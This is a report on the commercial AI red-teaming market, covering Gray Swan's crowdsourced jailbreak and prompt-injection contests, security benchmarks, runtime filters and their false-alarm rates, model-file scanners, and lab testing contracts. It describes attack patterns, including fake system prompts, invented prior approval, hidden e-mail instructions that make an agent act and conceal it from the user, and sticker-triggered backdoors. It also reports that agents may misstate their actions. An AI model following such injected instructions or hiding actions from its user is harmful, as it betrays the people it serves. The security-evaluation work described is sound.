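People who find new kinds of attack may even become more valuable, at least for a while. The agent did far better when it had a good collection of human ideas to work from, and a company with a private collection could give its own agents a head start over outsiders. Gray Swan tells customers that its competitions reveal new attacks weeks before they reach public databases. That lead is worth paying for, but to keep it, the company has to keep finding people who can discover new attacks.

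## Paid competitions as a source of attacks

Gray Swan finds such people by offering prizes to anyone who can break a model. In its first contest, in September and October 2024, 631 people made about 100,000 attempts on 25 models for $40,000, Gray Swan reports. The company then opened the Arena, a permanent platform for contests. In early December 2026, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, Gray Swan's public record of safety tests, listed totals of 19 contests, 147 models, 8.5 million conversations and more than $1 million in prizes, or roughly 12 cents a conversation.

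### How a contest works

Gray Swan's staff start by writing scenarios. In one from 2025, a shopping assistant has information that its user is 14, and the entrant has to get it to buy a gun. The assistant works in a sandbox, an isolated setting with imitation tools, so nobody receives a gun if it places the order. Gray Swan also hides which model runs the assistant. In a later contest it gave the models different random names for each entrant and listed them alphabetically, so that no model drew extra attacks because of its fame or its place on the list.

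An automated judge checks each submitted attack against written criteria and immediately returns a verdict. A successful attack is called a break. Gray Swan's rules for the spring 2025 contest, *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, let entrants appeal verdicts to experts at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models.

The prizes that spring came to $171,800. Half went to the people who broke the most behaviours, meaning the specific harmful acts that the scenarios forbade. All successful entrants shared another $45,000 according to their number of breaks. In the rules' example, a $15,000 pool divided among 3,000 breaks would pay $5 per break. The first person to break a model on all of a week's behaviours won $300. Gray Swan also paid for harmless requests that a model wrongly refused, since a model can look secure by refusing too much.

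Entrants had to write their attacks by hand and keep them private until 30 days after the contest. They could be disqualified for trying to identify a model, so someone who later published an attack might not know whose model it had broken. Gray Swan's *Agent Red-Teaming Leaderboard* names most of the models but lists some under code names such as Model Spica. The contest included several unreleased models, and the code names probably refer to these.

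### The 2025 contest on AI agents

The spring contest tested AI agents, which can act through tools such as e-mail and payment accounts. AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sponsored it. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts in a month, of which more than 62,000 succeeded. Entrants repeatedly broke all 22 models and elicited every target behaviour. The prize money came to less than $3 per successful attack.

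*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports an average success rate of 27.1 per cent for indirect prompt injections and 5.7 per cent for attacks typed directly into the chat. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, where indirect injections averaged 36.8 per cent and direct attacks 4.2 per cent. The overall average is 12.7 per cent, but the paper also reports 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, which is 3.4 per cent, so the averages must be calculated from a different count.

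The team then turned the entries into a benchmark called Agent Red Teaming (ART). The researchers filtered the successful attacks with a stricter automated judge and sampled up to five for each pairing of model and behaviour, which gave them 4,700 attacks. They tried these on 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. The models failed on 20 to 60 per cent of behaviours with one attack per behaviour, and most failed on nearly all of them with ten. Attacks that work on models their inventors never saw are much more useful to a security company than a list of old faults.

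Entrants could reuse some attacks with almost no changes. One template, with a new harmful request swapped in each time, worked on 58 per cent of the behaviours tested on Gemini 1.5 Flash. Common tricks included text disguised as a new system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and invented reasoning in which the model appeared to have already approved the request.

### Attacks that the user doesn't notice

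In late 2025 Gray Swan ran a contest on indirect prompt injection with a stricter definition of success. An attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its final reply. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent e-mails. A marketing e-mail contains hidden instructions to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack works, the user gets an ordinary summary and misses the deadline.

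Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe a two-part judge. A simple program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. A language model then scored the visible reply from 0 to 10 on criteria such as concealment, and the attack passed only if every score cleared a threshold of 7. Of the 41 scenarios, 32 used both parts. Adding the program makes the judge more reliable than a language model alone, because a program can look up whether an agent made a particular payment.

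In one competition with $40,000 in prizes, 464 people made 271,588 attempts to attack 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The researchers later replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44 to 81 per cent of the time, but none that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba, worked on Opus 4.5. A few attacks that beat the strongest model can therefore be more valuable than thousands that beat a weak one.

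Entrants had advantages that real attackers usually lack. They could read the whole conversation before writing the injection, and they knew which action the agent had to take. Gray Swan also asked vendors to turn off their filters, and most of the models ran without step-by-step reasoning. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as an upper bound, but only for attacks that get a single chance, because the contest didn't test attackers who adapt over several turns.

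Anthropic proposed the contest, and its models came out best. The paper's authors also include staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, among them Javier Rando, lead author of the *Position* paper, who now works at Anthropic. But the random names and the programmed checks left little room for favouritism. Amazon helped to design the scenarios, yet 51 per cent of the replayed attacks worked on its Nova 1 Premier, the second-worst result. The contest also covered models from xAI, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, none of which the paper names as a partner, so Gray Swan evidently didn't need a developer's sponsorship to attack its model and publish the score.

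The sponsors may also have gained an advantage in later contests, because partner labs receive the attacks on their own models and can train against them before the next round. Developers that stay out don't receive this data. New scenarios in each round reduce the advantage but probably don't remove it, since entrants reuse many tricks across scenarios.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection AI, lists one further round in the first quarter of 2026 and others in April, June, July and August.

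In October Gray Swan relaunched the Arena with a much larger contest, Indirect Prompt Injection Black. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the $300,000 in prizes, and that new scenarios were due each week until 2 November. The targets were agents in software that companies ship, and Reflection entered its own model, Beam, as a target. Sponsors have a good reason to pay for the contest if they want to find faults before criminals do, and they also have a say in whether there is another of that size.

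### Who receives the attacks

Gray Swan's researchers describe the same division of data from the late-2025 contest in both of their 2026 accounts. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), receive all of it. Partner labs receive the attacks on their own models and on open-weight ones. The public gets the test environments and 95 attacks on Qwen3 VL that failed against every closed model. Dziemian (2026) explains in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that these attacks were safe to publish because they would not compromise proprietary systems.

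That is a reasonable way to avoid handing out working attacks, but it leaves outside researchers with the weakest part of the collection. They can test their own attacks in the free environments, but they have to ask Gray Swan to test a model against the full benchmark. The governments are much better placed. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* says the centre will use the data to improve its own security tests, which don't depend on a lab's goodwill in the same way.

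Gray Swan also makes products from the attacks. Link (2026) writes in a May 2026 funding announcement, *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab*, that the Arena has generated more than a million attack records, which train the models behind Shade and the company's runtime filter, Cygnal. In *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, Gray Swan offers labs a contest built around the risks they care about, or an attacker model trained on Arena strategies and adapted to their rules. In *Stay Ahead of AI Threats*, it offers other customers a lead over public databases. Publishing the attacks would end that lead, so the company has a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to keep its best attacks secret.

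In the rules of the spring 2025 contest, however, Gray Swan told entrants, "Gray Swan doesn't train our defenses on your attacks", and said they were directly helping the labs and AISI's research. The company may have kept this promise by training Cygnal only on entries from other contests. But the promise didn't clearly cover Shade, which is an attack tool. Gray Swan says Shade draws on 1.8 million Arena attempts, which is roughly the spring contest's total. The spring entries therefore seem to have been used in a commercial product, which some entrants may not have expected.

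Training a model on more attacks doesn't always make it more resistant to new ones. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a small model separately on the attacks found by each of two automated tools. One tool had found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. Against new attacks on 40 difficult tasks, the model trained on the larger set lost control of up to 19, and the model trained on the smaller set lost at most 11. The larger set did worse in three of the four setups, which the researchers attributed partly to tools that kept rewording a few tricks.

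Human attackers also repeat themselves, and the contest rules gave them a reason to. In spring 2025, an entrant got no extra points for breaking the same behaviour twice on the same model, but could use one trick across many models and behaviours. In the late-2025 contest, one person used the most widely effective template, a claim that the agent was in a simulation with a control panel, for all 63 of the benchmark's attacks of that type, across 21 scenarios and nine models. Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact duplicates, so a copy with one changed word still counted.

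Breaks accumulated at a roughly steady rate throughout the contest, and Dziemian concludes that more effort always produced more breaks. But entrants can add breaks by reusing a successful template, so the steady rate doesn't show that they kept discovering new attacks.

### Hazard Hunt and the rate per attempt

Gray Swan's largest contest by number of attempts was the Hazard Hunt, held from 16 to 27 November 2026. Entrants broke models in 157,308 of 5.7 million attempts, or 2.8 per cent. Across the 24 ranked models, the success rate ranged from 0.3 per cent against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 per cent against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

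| Contest | Entrants | Attempts | Breaks | Breaks per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents, spring 2025 | almost 2,000 | 1.8 million | over 62,000 | 3.4% |
| Indirect prompt injection, late 2025 | 464 | 271,588 | 8,648 | 3.2% |
| Hazard Hunt, November 2026 | 4,508 | 5.7 million | 157,308 | 2.8% |

The similar overall rates don't show that models have barely improved, because the contests used different models and tasks and counted attempts differently. Hazard Hunt counts every message from an entrant, while the late-2025 contest counted each injection that an entrant tried. If a successful jailbreak takes ten messages, counting messages makes the rate a tenth of what it would be for whole conversations.

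The success rate also depends on who enters. If experts make 1,000 attempts and succeed 100 times, while beginners make 9,000 and succeed 20 times, the overall rate is 1.2 per cent. Without the beginners, it would be 10 per cent, though the model would be just as secure. In Hazard Hunt, only 1,179 of the 4,508 entrants broke anything, so the rest made an unknown but possibly large share of the attempts.

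Zou and Lin's team warns that late entry, by contrast, may have inflated the attack success rate against OpenAI's o3. The model joined the spring 2025 contest when entrants already had attacks that worked on other models.

A rate per attempt is most useful for comparing models within one contest. In late 2025, most of the models were each attacked by 130 to 160 people, who didn't know which model was which, and the models' ranking stayed largely stable as attempts accumulated. Nemotron's rate in Hazard Hunt was 38 times Terra's, a gap too large to be due to luck. Small differences are less reliable, because entrants chose where to spend their time and the judge normally scored each attack only once. An attack often failed when it was replayed on the model it had originally beaten.

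A model's attack success rate is a poor measure of how many kinds of harm it will allow. Only 0.5 per cent of about 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded, but those successes covered 13 of 37 behaviours. Successful attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro covered all 37. A company whose agent handles payments needs to know whether payments were among the 13, which it can't work out from an average.

### Lakera's games

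Lakera's attack game, Gandalf, was popular before Gray Swan held its first contest, and most people play it for fun. Players try to get a chatbot to reveal a password, and each level adds defences. For *Gandalf the Red* (2025), Niklas Pfister and colleagues at Lakera randomly assigned players to different models and defences, then released 279,000 of the players' attack prompts. Anyone can study these prompts, whereas Gray Swan keeps most of its attacks private. Random assignment also makes it easier to attribute differences in results to the defences rather than to which players chose to attack them.

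The researchers compared the attacks with messages from ordinary users, because a filter that blocks everything stops every attack but makes the application useless. Instructions telling the model to protect the password could make its answers to ordinary users worse even when nothing was blocked. Limiting the topics the application would discuss, combining several defences and responding to a user's earlier attempts all worked better. However, protecting a password in a game is very different from securing an agent with access to a bank account, and players lose nothing when they fail.

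Lakera's next benchmark, b3, came closer to testing real agents. Julia Bazinska and colleagues at Lakera built it with researchers at AISI and published it in October 2025. Each test freezes an agent at the moment when hostile text reaches its language model and measures what the model does next, which avoids simulating the whole agent. The benchmark has ten of these frozen moments, and its attacks come from 194,331 that people wrote while playing Gandalf: Agent Breaker, a version of the game about agents. Dziemian and colleagues credit b3 and ART with bringing large-scale crowdsourcing to tests of agent security.

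The b3 team tested more than 30 models and found that those that reason before answering tended to be more secure, but larger models did not. Gray Swan's evidence on reasoning is mixed. Reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet only slightly in the spring 2025 contest and made almost no difference to o3-mini. When Gray Swan replayed the later attacks on Moonshot's Kimi K2, they worked 30 per cent of the time with reasoning and 35 per cent without it. Both companies found at most a weak link between security and either size or general ability, so a buyer can't assume that the most capable model is the safest.

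### Private contests and the supply of attackers

Gray Swan also runs private contests for frontier labs. Matt Fredrikson told Kahn that models on the public Arena have their guardrails in place, whereas private contests sometimes use models without them. By guardrails he may have meant safety training as well as filters, since the filters were off in the late-2025 public contest. Gray Swan vets participants in the private contests, who can study model versions unavailable to outsiders but must sign nondisclosure agreements that prevent them from sharing what they find.

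Gray Swan offers labs private testing by the top performers in the Arena's public contests, and successful entrants on the relaunched platform can move on to paid work. By June 2025, the company had hired more than ten contractors and several full-time employees from the Arena (Gray Swan, 2025).

Fredrikson also told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack frontier models. In the 2024 contest, entrants broke some open models from Chinese developers within minutes, and clever entrants could usually break even the best-protected models within about a day. The top performer on the original Arena was a Melbourne lawyer who was good at tricking chatbots, but setting up an attack on an agent takes more technical skill. The Arena's community has stayed at about 15,000, measured by membership of its chat server, though Fredrikson said it would have shrunk without a lot of work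 by the company. The late-2025 contest had 464 entrants, far fewer than either the 15,000 or the 23,000 advertised in Gray Swan's *Test Safety at Scale*.

Yet Fredrikson thinks newcomers can still learn. He says an undergraduate, even from a non-technical subject, could "probably get from I've never done this before to pretty competent" without years of experience. The new Arena has beginners' challenges and training certificates. Hazard Hunt offers some support for his view, because it drew more than twice as many entrants as the spring 2025 contest and over a thousand of them managed a break. But Nemotron is much easier to break than Terra, so that number is weak evidence of how many people could break the strongest models.

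Both of Fredrikson's views could be right, since many people may be able to learn the known tricks while only a few invent new ones. In the late-2025 contest, a small number of skilled entrants disproportionately influenced the results, and four people wrote all the attacks in the four most widely effective groups. Fredrikson also has a business interest in each view, because a shortage of experts makes Gray Swan's network more valuable and a steady flow of beginners sustains it.

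Labs may come to rely less on these few people. In July 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-Red, an automated attacker it trained because it considered existing red-teaming methods too hard to scale, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026). Outside researchers who want to test OpenAI's models can't count on having access to GPT-Red, so they would still need people who know how to break those models.

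## Runtime filters sold by the same firms

A company that knows which attacks work can also sell software that blocks them, and most of these firms do. Robust Intelligence's AI Firewall, Lakera Guard, Gray Swan's Cygnal and HiddenLayer's AI Runtime Security are runtime filters. A filter checks requests for as long as the customer keeps paying, whereas a red-team test may last a few weeks. HiddenLayer's *Product Specific Terms* allow up to 16 million prompts a year for each application.

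### What happens to a request

A traveller might ask an AI assistant to summarise a hotel's reviews, one of which contains hidden instructions to add a pancake recipe. The assistant's software first sends the traveller's message to the filter, where a classifier, a model trained to tell harmful text from harmless text, scores it between 0 and 1. A higher score means the message is more likely to break the customer's rules. This one might score 0.02. If the blocking threshold is 0.5, the software passes the message to the assistant's language model, which then requests the reviews.

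The reviews go through the filter before the model reads them. If the hidden line pushes their score to 0.9, the software can withhold the page. If the filter misses the line, the model writes a summary with a recipe at the end, and the filter can check that reply before the traveller sees it. A worse attack might make the assistant e-mail the traveller's passport details to a stranger. The filter would then have to check the e-mail before the software sends it, because checking the final reply would be too late.

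According to Gray Swan's *How Cygnal Works*, customers write the filter's rules in ordinary language, such as a ban on specific financial advice, and choose which checks to run. Cygnal returns a score, and the customer's own software determines what happens next. Customers can also set a rule to record violations without blocking anything, to estimate roughly how often it would interrupt real users. Cygnal can reason before returning a score, but Gray Swan recommends leaving this off for most live traffic because it takes longer.

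Check Point now sells Lakera Guard as AI Guardrails. The product combines machine learning and language models with fixed rules, and Check Point's *AI Guardrails* says the company updates it daily. Customers choose among four levels of strictness. Check Point's *Policies* describes the first as lenient, with very few false alarms, and the fourth, which is the default, as "paranoid". Check Point warns customers to adjust the default if they want to avoid a high rate of false alarms.

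HiddenLayer's filter can let a request through, raise an alert, block the request or remove part of it, as TrueFoundry's *HiddenLayer* explains. For example, it can replace an e-mail address typed by a user with a placeholder before the text reaches the model. HiddenLayer also says it reconstructs an agent's whole session, including tool calls and data movement. That could help catch an attack whose individual steps look harmless.

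CX Today reports that the AI Firewall checked all inputs and outputs, much as its first version had done for older kinds of models. Cisco's successor product also checks traffic between agents and their tools.

Every check takes time. In *Gray Swan integration with TrueFoundry*, Dutta Gupta (2026) describes a gateway, which is software that sits between an application and its models. The gateway sends each prompt to Cygnal and the model at the same time. Cygnal typically answers in 100 to 300 milliseconds, while a commercial model takes at least 500, so the user doesn't notice the input check. If Cygnal reports a violation, the gateway cancels the request to the model. The output check adds a delay because it can't begin until the model has answered.

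The customer also has to decide what happens when the filter breaks down. The software can block every request until the filter recovers (failing closed) or let them all through (failing open). Gray Swan's sample code fails closed. TrueFoundry's connection to HiddenLayer fails open unless the customer changes the setting, so the chatbot would run without protection during a HiddenLayer outage.

### How model-file scanners work

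Protect AI and HiddenLayer also scan model files, which is separate from filtering requests. Many model files use a format called pickle, which can contain instructions as well as the model's numbers, and a computer may carry out those instructions as it loads the file. For example, a garden centre might download a free model that recognises plant diseases from photographs, and the file could contain an attacker's instruction to copy the centre's passwords. The model might still recognise diseases perfectly, and a runtime filter that reads only prompts and replies would not detect the instruction.

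Protect AI's free scanner, ModelScan, reads a file without loading it, so the instructions inside don't run. It looks for operations that don't belong in a model file, such as starting another program, and ranks what it finds by severity.

HiddenLayer's scanner examines a model's architecture, layers and weights (the numbers set during training) for signs of tampering, malicious code and backdoors. It also records the model's origin, licence and software dependencies. Customers can connect the scanner to their software release system, which can then stop a suspicious model from being deployed.

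A backdoor is harder to find than malicious code. Someone could train the plant model to call every leaf healthy if the photograph includes a small blue sticker. The file would contain no suspicious instructions, only slightly different weights, and the model would pass any test that didn't include the sticker. HiddenLayer states in its terms that it doesn't guarantee to detect every backdoor or case of tampering.

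### False alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose that a chatbot receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are attacks. Its filter catches 95 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everything else. It stops 950 attacks and misses 50. It also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless requests. If $p$ is the share of requests that are attacks, $d$ the share of attacks that the filter catches and $f$ the share of harmless requests that it flags, the share of alarms that are real is

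$$\frac{pd}{pd+(1-p)f} = \frac{950}{950+9{,}990} \approx 9\%.$$

More than nine in ten alarms are false, even though the filter is right about 99 per cent of the time. At the limit of 16 million prompts in HiddenLayer's terms, the same rates would produce almost 160,000 false alarms a year, or about 440 a day. A company can tolerate that more easily if each alarm only adds a note to a log, but a bank that blocks a customer halfway through a payment might lose that customer.

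Adding a second filter can reduce missed attacks or false alarms, but not both. Suppose it has the same error rates as the first and the two make mistakes independently. If the chatbot blocks whatever either filter flags, it stops about 998 of the 1,000 attacks, but false alarms almost double to nearly 20,000. If it blocks only what both filters flag, false alarms fall to about 100, but it misses almost 100 attacks. In practice, two filters will often misclassify the same unusual requests, so the second would probably help less.

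Tests can understate the share of a filter's alarms that are false by using a far higher proportion of attacks than a real chatbot would receive. *Benchmarking LLM Guardrail Providers* (Kumar, 2026) tested a filter from the security company Pangea on 400 prompts, half of them attacks. The filter caught 99 per cent of the attacks, and 75 per cent of its alarms were real, which means it flagged about a third of the harmless prompts. At those rates, with one attack per thousand requests, it would raise about 330,000 false alarms per million requests, and only 0.3 per cent of its alarms would be real. Kumar chose harmless prompts that touched on security, so ordinary traffic would probably cause fewer false alarms. TrueFoundry, which published the test, sells a gateway that connects customers to many companies' filters.

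### What the comparative tests found

ITPro's *Check Point buys Lakera to secure the full enterprise AI lifecycle* reports a detection rate above 98 per cent, a false-alarm rate below 0.5 per cent and a delay under 50 milliseconds for Lakera's product. At those rates, about one alarm in six would be real in the example above. Lakera has also advertised a false-alarm rate as low as 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. According to *Gate AI* (2026), that figure came from a private test Lakera ran after tuning the filter to each customer. *Gate AI* promotes a competing product, which is a motive to look for weaknesses in the claim.

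Two tests by people who don't sell filters produced much worse results. For *Evaluating the efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions* (2025), Savon Palit and Daniel Woods of the University of Edinburgh wrote or generated 500 prompts, about three quarters of them attacks, for four imaginary applications, including a translator and a personal finance assistant. They rated Lakera Guard and LLM Guard, a free filter from Protect AI, the best overall. Yet Lakera Guard caught only half the attacks when given the prompts alone. When the researchers put the application's instructions in front of each prompt, it caught 71 per cent, but its false alarm rate also rose, from 5.7 to 14 per cent. Only 121 of the prompts were harmless, so 5.7 per cent is about seven prompts.

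The results also depended on who or what had written the attacks. With the application's instructions included, Lakera Guard caught every attack from one automated tool but missed 83 per cent of those from another. LLM Guard missed 86 per cent of the second tool's attacks. LLM Guard was also slower, taking about 1.6 seconds per prompt, compared with at most about 0.3 for Lakera Guard.

The broadest comparison is *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a benchmark of 33 filters from 17 developers. It separates jailbreaks from prompt injections and also tests undisguised harmful requests. The three researchers work with an AI safety centre in Paris, a research training programme and Graz University of Technology. They received a grant from the UK AI Security Institute, and none of them sells filters.

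| Test | Lakera Guard: attacks caught | Lakera Guard: harmless prompts flagged | LLM Guard: attacks caught | LLM Guard: harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palit and Woods, prompts alone | 50.1% | 5.7% | 60.4% | 12.3% |
| Palit and Woods, with the application's instructions | 70.9% | 14.0% | 56.2% | 36.3% |
| Palit and Woods, public set of prompt injections | 70.7% | 0.7% | 41.4% | 1.0% |
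| Waibl and colleagues, prompt injections | 95.6% | 14.4% | about 63% | 1% or less |
| Waibl and colleagues, jailbreaks | 95.3% | 81.9% | about 63% | about 50% |

Lakera Guard caught more jailbreaks than any other filter in BELLS-O, but it also flagged 81.9 per cent of the harmless prompts. Waibl and colleagues had disguised these prompts as jailbreaks, for instance by writing them in code, and counted a filter as wrong if it flagged one. A company that sells protection against jailbreaks could reasonably reply that a coded request deserves suspicion even if its content is harmless.

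That defence doesn't cover the undisguised requests. Lakera Guard flagged 20.3 per cent of 300 ordinary harmless requests and caught 89.6 per cent of the harmful ones. Qwen3Guard, an open-weight filter from Alibaba, flagged none of the harmless requests and caught 94.9 per cent of the harmful ones.

Lakera Guard's default setting probably explains much of this. Waibl and colleagues tested the default, which Check Point's documentation describes as the strictest of the four levels. A customer who followed Check Point's advice to adjust it would see fewer false alarms but miss more attacks. The strict setting would also help explain why the filter caught far more prompt injections in BELLS-O than in the Edinburgh test, although the product may have improved in between. If a customer kept the default and one request in a thousand were an attack, fewer than 1 per cent of the filter's prompt injection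 alarms would be real. PIGuard, a detector that Waibl and colleagues ran on their own machine, caught slightly fewer injections, 92.1 per cent, but flagged only 0.3 per cent of harmless prompts, so almost a quarter of its alarms would be real at the same attack rate.

A customer can also use a general-purpose language model as the filter. In the Edinburgh test, GPT-3.5 caught nearly every attack but flagged between 43 and 86 per cent of harmless prompts. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) also found that filters based on language models generally caught more attacks but raised more false alarms. Newer models are better at telling attacks from harmless prompts. GPT-5.2 caught 90.5 per cent of the jailbreaks in BELLS-O and flagged 15.9 per cent of the disguised harmless requests, a far better balance than any specialised filter. But it took 1.25 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.21 for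 Lakera Guard, and cost about a dollar per thousand prompts. The general models did worse on prompt injection, where none caught more than 69.2 per cent, perhaps because Waibl and colleagues had instructed them to look for harm, not injections.

*SoK* (2025), a review of jailbreak filters, found that the same filter raised far fewer false alarms when it checked the model's reply as well as the user's prompt. A prompt may look alarming even when the model refuses it. But waiting for the reply means paying to generate it and losing the time saved by checking the prompt in parallel.

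Even a neutral test can favour one filter by accident. In an early run of BELLS-O, a small model from the French company Mistral got the highest score, about 97 per cent. Another Mistral model had written some of the test prompts, and Waibl and colleagues suspected that the filter was recognising that model's style. After they had a different model reword those prompts, the Mistral filter's score fell to 94 per cent, while no other filter's score changed much.

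BELLS-O left out multi-turn conversations, AI agents and attacks optimised against a particular target, and the Edinburgh prompts were also a fixed set. A real attacker who is blocked can try something else. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that attackers who adapt to a defence can defeat most published defences.

### Selling both the test and the remedy

HiddenLayer's automated attack product produces a report recommending guardrail settings for each weakness it finds, and HiddenLayer also sells the guardrails. Cisco automatically configures its own guardrails for the weaknesses its testing finds. This is convenient for customers, but it gives both companies a reason to look hardest for faults that their filters can fix.

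The best repair may be to limit what an AI system can do instead of adding a filter. If attackers can trick a dentist's booking assistant into deleting patients' records, the dentist can remove the assistant's permission to delete anything. This costs very little and also works against attacks nobody has invented yet, but the company selling the filter earns nothing from it.

When one firm supplies both the test and the filter, the results can also make the filter look better than it is. A firm might find 40 attacks that work on a customer's chatbot, adjust its filter to block them, run the same 40 again and report that the filter stopped them all. The customer would learn almost nothing about how the filter handles other attacks. Gray Swan trains both Shade and Cygnal on contest data, so both could miss a kind of attack absent from that data. A buyer of Cygnal would learn more from a test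 by another company.

Some automated findings are also less reliable than they appear. HiddenLayer's attack product uses an agent's replies to determine whether the agent misused its tools, and the company acknowledges in its terms that the product can't confirm whether the agent carried out a forbidden action. An agent may say it deleted a file when it didn't, so a customer who doesn't check could buy protection against something that never happened.

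The case for selling both red teaming and filters is that the attacks red teamers discover improve the filters. Robust Intelligence said that its automated red teaming supplied updates to its AI Firewall. Palit and Woods report that the company advertised the firewall as a defence against suffix search and Tree of Attacks, the latter of which its own researchers had helped to invent.

Lakera's filter draws on a private database of tens of millions of attack records that grows by roughly 100,000 a day, according to Check Point's *Introduction to AI Agent Security*. Some of the records come from Check Point's own red team. Lakera Guard caught the most prompt injections in BELLS-O, which fits the idea that attack data helps, but PIGuard came close with far fewer false alarms. Those results don't show which would catch more injections if both were set to raise the same number of false alarms.

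The companies do recommend some remedies they don't charge for. Check Point tells customers to write secure instructions for their model before adding any filters. HiddenLayer's attack product tests those instructions for weaknesses, which customers can fix by rewriting the instructions. HiddenLayer also says its filter should supplement, not replace, a customer's other security measures, though that statement appears in a contract that limits its liability, so the company also had a legal reason to include it.

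These companies still have a commercial incentive to focus on filters. SiliconANGLE's *As AI security concerns rise, HiddenLayer raises $100M and Huskeys bags $27M* (2026) reports that HiddenLayer will use its latest investment to expand its runtime products. Customers rarely publish their test reports, so outsiders can't easily compare the faults found by companies that sell filters with those found by companies that sell only tests. Companies that sell both have a clear incentive to slant their reports, but there is little public evidence on whether they do.

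Outsiders can test the filters if the seller lets them. Palit and Woods identified 13 products in 2024 but could evaluate only seven, mostly because sellers didn't take part. Robust Intelligence offered no trial. Lakera gave the researchers free access, and they published a table showing how often its filter missed attacks. BELLS-O didn't include Cygnal or the filters from HiddenLayer and Cisco. When Cisco launched its version of Robust Intelligence's technology, the journalist Beth Pariseau quoted an analyst who said Cisco would "have to prove that this thing actually works" and wanted to know how often it raised false alarms and missed attacks.

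## Contracts with AI labs: payment, access and secrecy

Only an AI lab can give outside testers access to its unreleased models. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that control of this access, and of a model's data and logs, lets labs largely decide what outsiders assess, who does it, who pays and what the public learns. Most of the labs' contracts with testers are secret, but OpenAI published extracts from some of its own in November 2025.

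### What OpenAI offers and what it asks for

By default, OpenAI gives outside testers models that are ready for public use. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) also describes deeper access for tests that need it. Before releasing GPT-5, the company shared early versions of the model, versions with fewer safeguards and some of its own test results. Several organisations could also read the model's reasoning, the text it produces before answering.

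Testing a model without its safeguards shows how much dangerous knowledge a jailbreak could expose. Suppose a chatbot answers 2 of 100 dangerous questions. An outsider with an ordinary account sees the same 2 answers whether the model would answer 90 of the questions without its safeguards or only 3. A good jailbreak could release a lot of dangerous knowledge in the first case, but would matter much less in the second.

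OpenAI offers to pay every outside assessor, in money or in free use of its models, and some decline. It didn't publish the amounts. It says payment never depends on the results, which rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but an assessor that hopes to work for OpenAI again may still hesitate to write a harsh one.

In return, testers sign non-disclosure agreements and submit their writing to OpenAI for approval. One contract extract lets a tester use its work for research, publication and teaching if the use is non-commercial, discloses nothing confidential and has OpenAI's written approval. Confidential information includes unreleased models, their outputs and the terms of the contract, so testers couldn't freely compare their contracts.

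Another extract has looser terms, with most secrecy duties ending after two years. Researchers can publish non-commercial results from publicly released versions of OpenAI's model without approval, but they still need approval to publish results from unreleased versions.

Suppose a tester finds in May that an early version of a model will help plan a burglary. OpenAI retrains the model and releases a version in July that refuses. The May version remains unreleased, so under either extract the tester needs OpenAI's approval to publish the finding that summer. The public might learn only that the July version refuses.

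OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It lists three reports published after such a review, by the evaluation organisations METR and Apollo Research and the security company Irregular. The list is some evidence that testers can get approval, but it leaves out any report that OpenAI refused to approve or that a tester decided not to write.

The ban on commercial use would be a problem for a company such as Gray Swan, which turns attacks into products, because it couldn't train its filter on attacks it had found for OpenAI without OpenAI's permission. But OpenAI treats red teaming as separate from the assessments it describes, so its contracts with red-teaming companies may have different terms.

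OpenAI also advises testers on their methods. *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks anyone measuring the capabilities of OpenAI's models to include a test through Codex, the company's coding agent, because a weak setup can make a model look less capable than it is. The advice seems sound, since in one of AISI's cybersecurity tests a tenfold increase in the computing budget improved performance by up to 59 per cent.

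OpenAI recommends testing safeguards with the strongest credible attack within a stated budget. As an example, it cites a test in which AISI's experts found a single jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked across the malicious cybersecurity requests OpenAI had given them. They used Codex to build software that kept applying the jailbreak over a long conversation. OpenAI was willing to publicise this failure, though AISI, as a government body, had less to fear from publishing it than a contractor would.

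### The negotiations over publication

By autumn 2026 the labs were negotiating with evaluators over embedded assessments, in which the evaluators would work inside the labs' offices with nearly the same access as employees. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI made a similar promise days later.

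Both labs privately asked for significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* (2026). The labs feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch evaluators work and stopping evaluators from working at two labs at once. If labs also applied the second rule to red-teaming companies, it would be a serious problem for Gray Swan, which works for several labs.

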